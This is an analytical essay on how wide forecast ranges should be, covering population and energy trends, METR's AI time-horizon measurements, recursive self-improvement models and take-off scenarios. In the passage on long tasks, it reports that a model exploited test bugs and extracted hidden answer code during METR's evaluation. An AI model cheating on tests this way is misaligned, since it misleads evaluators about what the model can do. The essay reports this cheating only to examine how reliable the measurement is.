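Flexible plans need some way of deciding when to change course. In *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) describe plans that combine early actions with warning signals and trigger points at which planners must decide. They were answering Hausfather and Peters, who had criticised RCP8.5 and asked for probabilities on emissions scenarios. Flood defences can take decades to plan and last more than fifty years, so Lawrence and her colleagues thought it unwise to rely on one set of best guesses.

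Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revise their assumptions about long timelines if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. They also propose that security measures should respond to what AI systems can do, even before release, while help for displaced workers can respond to measured effects on jobs, provided that governments build the systems to deliver it in advance.

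The same researchers caution against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. AI systems had already passed professional examinations, and difficult tests had become too easy for them, without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people dispute what each threshold means once systems reach it. This caution is compatible with the researchers' advice on triggers if a trigger requires planners only to revise the reference case, without committing them to a particular response.

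The wording of a trigger can change its date a lot. Suppose that "several weeks" means 80 hours of work, and that time horizons double every six months from their levels in early 2026. The horizon for 50 per cent success would reach 80 hours in mid-2027, but the horizon for 80 per cent success would not get there until autumn 2028. When planners set a trigger, they should specify the success rate, the kinds of project and the amount of human help allowed, to avoid arguing in 2027 about whether it has been met.

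## Why population and energy trends are easier to bound

Much of what will shape population and energy use in 2050 already exists. Roughly two-thirds of the people who will be alive then are alive today, and they will still live in many of today's buildings and draw electricity from some of today's power stations. A forecaster can count these people and buildings now and has to guess only about the rest.

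*Momentum* steadies population trends. Where women have long had many children, many girls have yet to reach childbearing age. When they do, births stay high for decades, even if each woman has only about two children. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that the number of women aged 15 to 49 will grow from nearly 2.0 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. It attributes 79 per cent of projected population growth up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to momentum. Momentum can also lower births. In countries whose populations have already peaked, such as China and Germany, the number of women in this age group should fall by a third by 2054, so policies to raise birth rates will have less and less effect.

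Population momentum fades over longer periods. The US National Academies cite 1998 World Bank projections in which about half the people alive at the time would still be living in 2050, but would make up only a third of the population.

Energy use changes slowly because power stations, buildings and vehicles last a long time. Suppose power stations last 40 years, an equal number close each year, and new ones need half as much fuel for the same output. After ten years, a quarter of the stations are new and fuel use has fallen by only an eighth. If cars last 15 years and improve by as much, drivers replace two-thirds of them in ten years and fuel use falls by a third. Toth and colleagues told modellers to pay particular attention to industries with long lead times, such as forestry and electricity.

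Energy use can change faster than equipment is replaced. Owners can close a power station early or run it for fewer hours, as many American coal plant owners did when gas became cheap. People can also leave their cars at home, as they did in 2020.

### How fast a range widens

*Trend stability* means how little a trend's growth rate changes over the period being forecast. Suppose that a quantity starts at Y and should grow at a rate of g a year, but that the true rate may be higher or lower by s throughout. After T years of continuous growth, the high path reaches Y × exp((g + s)T) and the low path Y × exp((g − s)T), where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. Dividing one by the other gives the spread:

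high path ÷ low path = exp(2sT)

The starting level and the expected growth rate both cancel out of the ratio between the high and low bounds. In proportional terms, a fast trend is therefore as easy to bound as a slow one if its growth rate is equally steady.

| Illustration | Possible error in yearly growth (s) | Spread after 50 years | Time until the high path is twice the low one |
|---|---|---|---|
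| World population | 0.3 percentage points | 1.35 | about 116 years |
| World energy use | 1 percentage point | 2.7 | about 35 years |

If the expected population is 10 billion, a spread of 1.35 means a range from about 8.6 to 11.6 billion. If the expected rate of energy use is 30 terawatts, a spread of 2.7 means a range from about 18 to 49 terawatts.

These values of s are only illustrations, but 0.3 points is reasonable for world population. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, using UN data, puts annual growth at roughly 1.2 per cent at the start of the 2000s and 0.8 per cent in the year to October 2025, a fall of 0.4 points over a quarter of a century.

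The formula assumes that the error has the same size and direction every year. If yearly errors were independent, most would cancel, and the range would widen with the square root of time. With a typical yearly error of 1 point, the spread after 50 years would be about 1.15 instead of 2.7 (taking one standard deviation on each side). Actual errors fall between these two cases, but they tend to persist because a forecaster who misjudges a growth rate has usually missed a lasting influence on it.

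### The population record

The longest projection of world population examined in the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) covered about 40 years and missed by 4 per cent. Some national censuses may undercount people by that much. Our World in Data compared UN projections since 1968 with later figures and found that short- and medium-term totals were often close, but it notes that projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10 per cent.

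Errors for single countries were larger and sometimes exceeded 50 per cent. One reason is migration, which cannot change the world total. Age groups were also harder to project than totals, especially the very young and the very old. Momentum does not help demographers project the number of very young children ten years ahead, because no one who will be under five then has been born yet.

Small revisions can still overturn a conclusion. Over the past decade, the United Nations has cut its projection of world population in 2100 by 6 per cent, or about 700 million people, partly because of low fertility in China. The cut is equivalent to less than a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year, yet the UN's estimate of the chance that population will peak this century rose from around 30 per cent to 80 per cent. When a curve is nearly flat, a slight change in growth can move the peak by decades.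 Either edition would have been adequate for planning food supplies for 2100, but the two editions support opposite answers about whether growth will end this century.

### American energy forecasts for 2000

Energy forecasts have a worse record. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, reviewed long-term forecasts of American energy use in 2000. The Department of Energy had collected dozens of them from the 1970s, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range, a level almost every forecaster would have thought implausibly low.

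The actual figure was 103 exajoules, or about 3.3 terawatts on average over the year. The last column below, calculated by reversing the formula, gives the constant error in yearly growth from publication to 2000 that would produce each overestimate.

| Forecast | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Overestimate | Implied error in yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 | 37% | 0.8 points |
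| Dupree and West, 1972 | 201 | 95% | 2.4 points |
| Dupree, 1975 | 172 | 67% | 2.1 points |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | 63% | 2.3 points |

An error allowance of 1 point would have been too small for three of the four. With an allowance of 2.4 points, the top of the range after 50 years is 11 times the bottom, which is too wide for most planning. World energy use has been steadier than America's, and the IIASA reference scenario was about right for 2025, but America shows how far a single country can depart from its trend.

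American energy use had risen in step with economic output for decades, so the trend looked very reliable. The Department of the Interior's official 1972 forecast assumed growth of 3.6 per cent a year because that had been the rate for the previous two decades, according to Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002). The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 then led people to use energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped rising in step with output.

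Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that were close to the actual ones, but still overestimated energy use by more than 60 per cent. Other researchers later found that models of this kind gave the right answer only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The models left out how technology responds to prices and policy, so high and low variants with believable prices would all have missed the outcome.

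An early check can also mislead. The 1963 forecast from Resources for the Future, a research institute, was almost exactly right for 1980, but only because two errors cancelled. In the 1960s energy use grew faster than projected, and after the first oil shock it grew more slowly than projected. Anyone who checked the forecast in 1980 would have gained confidence in it just as it began to go wrong.

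Craig and colleagues name one exception to the general failure, Amory Lovins's low-energy scenario. Lovins wanted to show that such a future was possible, and his total for energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right. The details were much less accurate. The scenario had energy use falling by 2000, but actual use grew by 1.7 per cent a year in the 1990s. It also had renewable sources supplying about a quarter of the country's energy, but they supplied 7 per cent.

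In a survey of nearly 200 energy specialists, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave the analysis in Lovins's study an E, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A minus. A planner in the late 1970s who asked experts which surprise scenarios to take seriously would have learned mostly about the experts' own preferences.

Some forecasters of the period did anticipate the slowdown by looking for physical limits. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento Valley had air conditioning, so the state's energy commission reasoned that electricity demand for cooling could not keep growing as it had. This helped the commission argue, correctly, that overall electricity growth would slow. The limit was not completely firm, because people could have built bigger houses or kept them colder.

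### Totals, parts and published ranges

More recent American projections can be checked more systematically, because the Energy Information Administration (EIA) compares each edition of its *Annual Energy Outlook* with what happened. The figures below come from the EIA's *Comparison of AEO Reference case projections with realized outcomes, 1994-2021*. Those for nuclear, wind and solar power cover editions from 2007 onwards.

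| Quantity | Average error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% |
| Household energy use | 7.0% | 67% |
| Natural gas use | 8.9% | 55% |
| Oil use | 10.5% | 73% |
| Coal use | 36.0% | 80% |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% |
| Price of imported crude oil | 45.6% | 33% |

The averages combine projections for the next year with projections for much later years, so they understate the errors at long range.

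The projected total was more accurate than most of its parts, partly because errors offset each other. The EIA's projections of electricity from coal were too high 98 per cent of the time, and its projections of electricity from gas were too low about 92 per cent of the time, since gas was replacing coal. If four equal parts each have a typical error of 20 per cent and the errors are independent, the typical error of the total is 10 per cent. But a shared cause, such as the slow economy after 2008, pushes many parts in the same direction, which helps explain why the total was too high in four projections out of five.

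Nuclear power was easier to project than the total, and solar power was much harder. Nearly all of America's nuclear output came from reactors that were already running when the EIA made its projections, while most of the solar panels had yet to be built. Similarly, the number of adults is easier to project than the number of small children.

An error in the reference case matters less if the outcome falls between the high and low cases. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) does not give an overall count of how often this happened, but it describes several failures. Natural gas production exceeded nearly all the projections from the late 2000s, and in some years it exceeded even the case that assumed plentiful oil and gas. Coal use fell faster than in the reference case and most of the alternative cases. The range for oil "generally bounded" what happened, although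 even the cases that assumed plentiful oil underestimated how fast production would rise.

Past forecast errors can provide a better range than high and low scenarios. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, fitted a bell curve to the errors of earlier EIA projections and placed it around the newest one. For example, if projections for ten years ahead have typically missed by 10 per cent, an 80 per cent interval runs about 13 per cent to either side. For a variety of energy quantities, this described the uncertainty better than the EIA's own scenarios did. The method needs many past projections, and it works only while errors stay roughly the same size.

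### Solar power

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) projections of total energy demand were also largely accurate, but its projections of solar power were far too low. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland found this by examining every edition of the agency's *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, in a 2025 study they summarise in pv magazine. Even in the agency's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, yearly installations of solar power peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040. The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024, already about 90 per cent of that peak.

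The EIA's forecasts were wrong partly because its reference case has to assume that tax credits expire on schedule, and Congress kept extending the credits for wind and solar power. That does not explain the error in the IEA's net-zero scenario, which was supposed to show what very ambitious policy could achieve. Costs fell and factories expanded faster than the agency's modellers thought possible.

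Roger Pielke Jr, a political scientist, reviews the same data in *Hits and Misses* (The Honest Broker, 2025). Solar installations far exceeded the scenarios the IEA designed around climate goals, while nuclear generation has been below all of them since 2010. Pielke suggests that where technology moves this fast, "what if" scenarios may be more useful than those limited to what seems plausible today.

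Coal projections also changed a great deal between editions. The outlooks of 2006 to 2008 projected very large growth in coal power, but by 2010 the agency had cut that projection substantially. By contrast, Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*, report that the 2025 edition raised its projection of near-term coal use by around 6 per cent in a single year. It also projected that solar power would more than quadruple by 2035.

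### When the starting point moves

The spread formula takes the starting level as known, but researchers keep revising their figures for the past. This matters for the scenarios of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors. Banks use these scenarios to test how climate change and climate policy might affect their loans and investments.

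In *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?*, Pui, Werner and colleagues (2026) compared four vintages of the NGFS scenarios. They tracked 254 variables, such as steel production and solar investment, across five scenarios and three models. For each variable, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest 2020 figures across the four vintages, using the same model and scenario. They then set every path to the same 2020 value and measured how far apart the five scenarios were by 2025. For nearly 80 per cent of the variables, the 2020 gap between vintages was larger than the 2025 spread between scenarios.

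The revisions could be large. For example, the figure for world steel production in 2020 rose from roughly 1.7 billion tonnes in the earliest of the four vintages to nearly 2.0 billion in a later one, then fell in the newest. The NGFS published all of these figures after 2020 had ended.

Changes to the models also mattered. After Pui and colleagues removed the differences in starting figures, the same scenario still varied more across vintages than the five scenarios varied from one another, for at least 85 per cent of variables up to 2025 and about half up to 2050. Carbon prices and total emissions varied much less across vintages, because the scenarios' climate targets largely determine them.

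The near-term result is partly due to the design, because scenarios that begin at the same point with similar policies cannot move far apart in five years. Over the period to 2050, revised starting figures outweighed the scenario spread for only 23 per cent of variables. However, that comparison overstates the scenario spread relative to the starting gap, because it combines scenario differences at six dates but counts the starting gap only once. If two scenarios differed by the same amount at all six dates, the measure of spread would be about 2.4 times that amount.

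The study did not test whether any vintage was accurate. A later vintage may well be closer to the truth, in which case the revisions are a sign of progress. But a bank that treated the five scenarios from one vintage as the full range for 2025 would have missed the variation between vintages, which was larger for most of these quantities.

If the starting value may also be off by a proportion of about e in either direction, the spread becomes exp(2(e + sT)). With e at 5 per cent and s at 1 percentage point a year, the errors in the starting value and the growth rate contribute equally after five years. For forecasts of less than five years, a planner gains more from measuring the starting value more accurately than from improving the theory of growth.

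### Two views of an unsteady trend

The surprise method needs a fairly steady trend, because a scenario can fall far outside the conventional range only if that range is narrow. Even in energy, if the growth rate could be off by 1 point a year in either direction, the conventional range spans a factor of two after 35 years, and a surprise scenario that doubles the reference becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary forecasts. If the growth rate could be off by 20 points a year, the range would span a factor of two in less than two years.

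One could instead conclude that unsteady trends are the reason to use the method. If growth rates hardly changed, high and low variants would be enough, and surprise scenarios would mostly waste planners' time. American energy use followed a smooth trend for decades, which made forecasters too confident. After the trend broke, an unconventional scenario was closer to the truth than the official ones.

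The American case only partly supports the second view, because the trend was steady before it broke. Forecasters in 1972 knew what the conventional future was, so Lovins could describe a clear departure from it. When a trend has never been steady, forecasters lack that starting point, which matters more for surprises in size than for surprises in kind.

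## Bounding forecasts of AI take-off

METR's time horizon is the best-known candidate for a reference trend in AI capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon for 50 per cent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 per cent. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven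 performance. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Later estimates of the doubling time are much shorter. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 gives a doubling every 129 days since 2023 (95 per cent confidence interval 104 to 158 days). *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The Government Office for Science figures imply a doubling about every three months.

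Some of this variation comes from the choice of starting date. The Government Office for Science counts from a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the same horizon for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Both can be right if the best horizon hardly changed between those dates. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours takes about seven and a half doublings, which average three months each if the count starts in March 2024 and nearly five if it starts a year earlier.

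### Projecting the horizon to 2029

Over the 46 months from February 2026 to the end of 2029, a path that doubles every three months ends about 430 times as high as one that doubles every seven months. This follows from the spread formula, exp(2sT), where s is half the difference between the high and low growth rates and T is the time in years. The continuous growth rates are 2.77 and 1.19 a year, so s is 0.79, and T is 3.83.

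An s of 0.79 is an error of 79 percentage points a year, compared with the 1 point used earlier for world energy. With an error that large, the high path is twice the low one after about five months, whereas for energy this takes 35 years.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original estimate | 1,100 hours (about 7 working months) |
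| 158 days | Slow end of the newest fit | 5,600 hours (about 3 working years) |
| 129 days | Newest fit | 22,000 hours (about 11 working years) |
| 104 days | Fast end of the newest fit | 135,000 hours (about 68 working years) |
| 3 months | Growth from March 2024 to February 2026 | 495,000 hours (about 250 working years) |

All five rows start from 12 hours. A forecaster who trusts METR's newest fit completely still has a range spanning a factor of 24.

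The starting figure, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, is also uncertain. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range. Two forecasts with the same starting figure, one doubling every three months and the other every seven, would take about 20 months to differ by that much. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real.

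The shape of the curve doesn't narrow the forecasts much either. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its data better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a particular date. But that comparison used AI models released up to March 2025, before most of the apparent acceleration. METR also declines to fit an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. This is a sensible reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also means the data cannot rule one out.

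### Where the measure gives out

Even the lowest figure in the table is about 70 times the longest horizon METR can measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models were already solving some of the hardest tasks. METR's enlarged task set (METR, 2026) included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

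Cheating makes results on long tasks even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting bugs in the tests and, in one task, extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Four months of growth from 12 hours would have produced a horizon of about 18 hours if it doubled every seven months and 30 hours if it doubled every three months, so the test could not distinguish between the two trends.

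The tasks are also tidier than most work, because METR needs to score them automatically. METR's *Notes* list a separate exercise in which about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard test would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the extrapolations with data that OpenAI released on its internal work. At 80 per cent success, the horizon for that work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. Four months is a short period, but the criticism matters because take-off would require the work inside AI companies to speed up.

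### A model of research feedback

A trend line cannot show whether growth will speed up, so forecasters also need a model of the cause. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, develop a series of models in which AI helps to improve AI. A simplified version of their basic model uses five symbols:

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability.
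- *g* is the growth rate of *A*.
- *f* is feedback, the percentage by which research effort rises when *A* rises by 1 per cent, because better models do more of the research.
- *d* is difficulty, the percentage by which the same research effort yields less growth when *A* rises by 1 per cent, because the easier ideas are gone.
- *k* is a constant that depends on the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power, both held fixed for now.

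If twice the research effort produces twice the growth, then:

g = k × A^(f − d)

When *f* is greater than *d*, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no extra people or chips. When *f* equals *d*, growth continues at a constant rate, and when *f* is smaller, growth slows. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *f* has been smaller than *d*, and firms have needed ever more researchers to keep progress steady.

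Suppose *d* is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months. Each later doubling takes 2^(d − f) times as long as the one before it.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if f = 0.6 | Months needed if f = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Second | 10.6 | 6.1 |
| Third | 13.9 | 4.6 |
| Fourth | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Fifth | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Total | 75 | 25 |

With *f* at 0.6, progress fizzles out unless people or computing power are added. With *f* at 1.4, each doubling is so much faster than the last that any number of them would take no more than 33 months in total. In practice, something would reduce *f* before then.

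Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their figures, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports suggest that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. In the simplified model, this makes *f* about 0.6 times *d*, as in the middle column of the table.

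The 9 per cent deserves little weight. It comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, and the 15 per cent threshold depends on guesses about how laboratories divide their spending. The gain per point also seems to be rising. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a short note on the longer paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) say that the least certain link is the extent to which better models speed up algorithmic progress. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

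### What a doubling of pace means

METR studied the feedback directly from August to October 2026 by examining internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to the use of AI, with much uncertainty.

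This is the strongest evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but it does not show that *f* exceeds *d*. Outside the simplified model, laboratories keep hiring people and buying chips, which offsets the growing difficulty. If those inputs grow at a steady rate *n*, efficiency growth eventually settles at n ÷ (d − f). When *d* is 1, that rate is *n* without feedback and 2*n* when *f* is 0.5, so moderate feedback can permanently double the pace of progress without accelerating it further.

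The calculation for Anthropic puts *f* a little closer to the threshold. Capability depends on both training computing power and efficiency, and only efficiency sped up, so it must account for the whole increase in pace. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to triple each year, while training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year. On those figures, efficiency would have to grow more than three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. That requires an *f* of about 0.7, still below the threshold, if growth has had time to settle.

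*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and self-amplification can start before anyone sees an acceleration. A better sign of take-off would be a speed-up that keeps growing while staff and computing power grow at their usual rates. A single doubling measured over a year cannot show whether a speed-up keeps growing in this way.

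Some readers drew stronger conclusions from the study. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away and that there is no clear bottleneck. METR reported seeing no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times during the study. It warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

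Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sarma and colleagues had foreseen this problem. They call the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains, and note that the laboratories best placed to measure it have commercial reasons not to share the results.

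### Limits from computing power and experiments

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect than METR found for the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, used a firmer number, an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff add each day. Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled an individual researcher's output, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Colleagues at METR disagreed with some of Kwa's assumptions.

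Even if the employees are right about their own work, the company won't necessarily progress 12 times as fast. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, four for coding and analysis and six for waiting while experiments run. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, the project still takes over six weeks, so it finishes only about 1.6 times as fast. If the coding and analysis took no time at all, it would finish about 1.7 times as fast.

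The same arithmetic applies to the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55 per cent of what it was. Further improvements to that process cannot bring the total below 50 per cent. Other algorithms are also limited. Software that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient.

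How tightly computing power limits research depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour and computing power can replace each other, using data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. They acknowledge in their later paper with Cunningham that the results were inconclusive.

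If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, research effort can grow no faster than the supply of chips, which has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. With *d* at 1, efficiency would then settle into doubling about every seven months. A laboratory with an *f* of 1.4 might make the first three doublings in the table, reach this limit and slow down again. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Efficiency would still have risen eightfold in about 19 months, enough to disrupt most plans made at the start.

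The limit can also move. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could sustain an acceleration even where algorithms alone could not. It would be slower, though, because data centres and power stations take time to build.

### A reference and three surprises

Nobody can measure a horizon of 22,000 hours, so take-off scenarios need another unit. One option is a year of progress at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 is then 2 units per calendar year, and its range of 1.3 to 3 gives the low and high variants. The surprise scenarios below are illustrations covering 2027 to 2029.

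| Scenario | Pace in 2027 | Pace in 2028 | Pace in 2029 | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Low variant | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| High variant | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Feedback accelerates | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Progress stalls | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Training halts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three surprises fall outside the variants, as the method requires. Measuring the scenarios in years of progress makes them easier to compare, but it also makes the variants look close together when the uncertainty is large. If a year of progress multiplies the time horizon by seven, as a 129-day doubling time implies, the high variant's time horizon in hours is more than 20,000 times the low variant's.

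The reference scenario would have been a surprise at the start of 2026. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. A set of scenarios published in January 2026 would probably have had a reference pace close to 1 and needed a new edition by November.

In the scenario where *feedback accelerates*, agents begin to run whole research projects in 2027, and each new model improves the next one faster than ideas become scarce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor unaided, but that this could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research vary widely and change quickly. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model in which AI automates 99 per cent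 of AI research in about 2032. By November, Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's data, thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of 2027.

Take-off could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish capabilities that help improve algorithms from broader ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback requires only the narrow kind. A health ministry might therefore see modest improvements in its own software while research models inside the laboratories advanced much faster. This scenario differs in kind from the reference scenario, and a single index of capability could hide it.

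In the scenario where *progress stalls*, the recent pace had a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that this cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It forecasts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable part of spending on computing power, because spending on it can then grow only about as fast as total spending. Shortages of electricity or capital could also slow growth in the total. Whitfill and Cunningham list several other possible bottlenecks, such as data, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

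In the *training halts* scenario, developers or governments stop training after an accident. A short pause would hardly matter. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, a two-week pause leaves it about 7 per cent shorter than it would have been, which is far too small a difference for METR to detect.

A longer halt would need wide agreement, because a developer that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals. On 12 September, after several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, as The Indian Express reports, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed it. Anthropic was still progressing at about twice its earlier pace in METR's data, which ran into October. A long halt is therefore still well outside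 conventional expectations.

A stall and a halt produce similar totals but require different plans. In a stall, nobody knows how to make much better models, and a ministry can probably rely on several quiet years. After a halt, developers could resume within days, perhaps with more chips than before. Even a year's halt would reduce the 2029 horizon by a factor of only about seven. That is well within the 24-fold range from METR's newest fit, so a planner who looked only at the final figure might not notice the halt.

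### Tests of AI as a researcher

How likely the accelerating scenario is depends mostly on how good AI is at research, and the tests so far give conflicting answers.

The results that most favour acceleration come from optimisation problems, where the aim is to make something faster or more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues draw on the technical reports that developers publish with new models, in which AI generally outperforms people given 8 to 40 hours for the same problem. But the same models seldom succeed at complex debugging, which is also a large part of research.

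The evidence on research ideas is mixed too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and others in which AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's. They also cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra, which found that AI had weaknesses in choosing ideas and carrying them out. Those weaknesses fit the reference scenario, as does what METR heard at Anthropic, that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people.

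The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR compared the costs of AI agents and people. The test used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving a record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimated that some models were never better value than people, and that the others were better value only for budgets of $3,300 at most.

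The disagreement arises partly because AI was measured against different amounts of human work. On the optimisation problems, it competed with people who had a few days at most, but in the contest it had to improve on nearly two years of volunteers' work. METR had seen a similar pattern in earlier tests, where agents often beat people at simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks became harder. The contest also left out the newest models, which might do better.

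The remaining disagreement is about whether optimisation or originality matters more. If AI progress consists mainly of many small improvements, the optimisation results are the better guide to *f*. If it depends on rare new methods, originality matters more, and feedback may stay weak for some time. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original.

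The training contest offers a little evidence for small improvements. Since May 2024, 82 recorded steps have made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4 per cent per step. But the contest keeps the task fixed and uses a small model, which probably favours gradual tuning. The agents' gains of 1 and 1.5 per cent were below that average, although the agents started from a version that people had already improved 78 times.

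Because the contest is public, later models may learn its methods during training, so each repeat of METR's test should start from the latest record. A planner could then revise the reference scenario when agents first improve the record more cheaply than people across the full $10,000 budget.

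## Bounding forecasts of AI adoption

Faster research inside AI companies makes little difference to a hospital until the hospital buys an AI system and its staff use it. Adoption is easier to observe than capability because governments and central banks survey it regularly, but their results differ. In late 2025, three American surveys put AI adoption at 18, 41 and 78 per cent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared the three and found that each measures something different.

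### Who counts as a user

| Survey | Who answers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Firms of all sizes | Firms that used AI in the previous two weeks | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI in their job | 41% |
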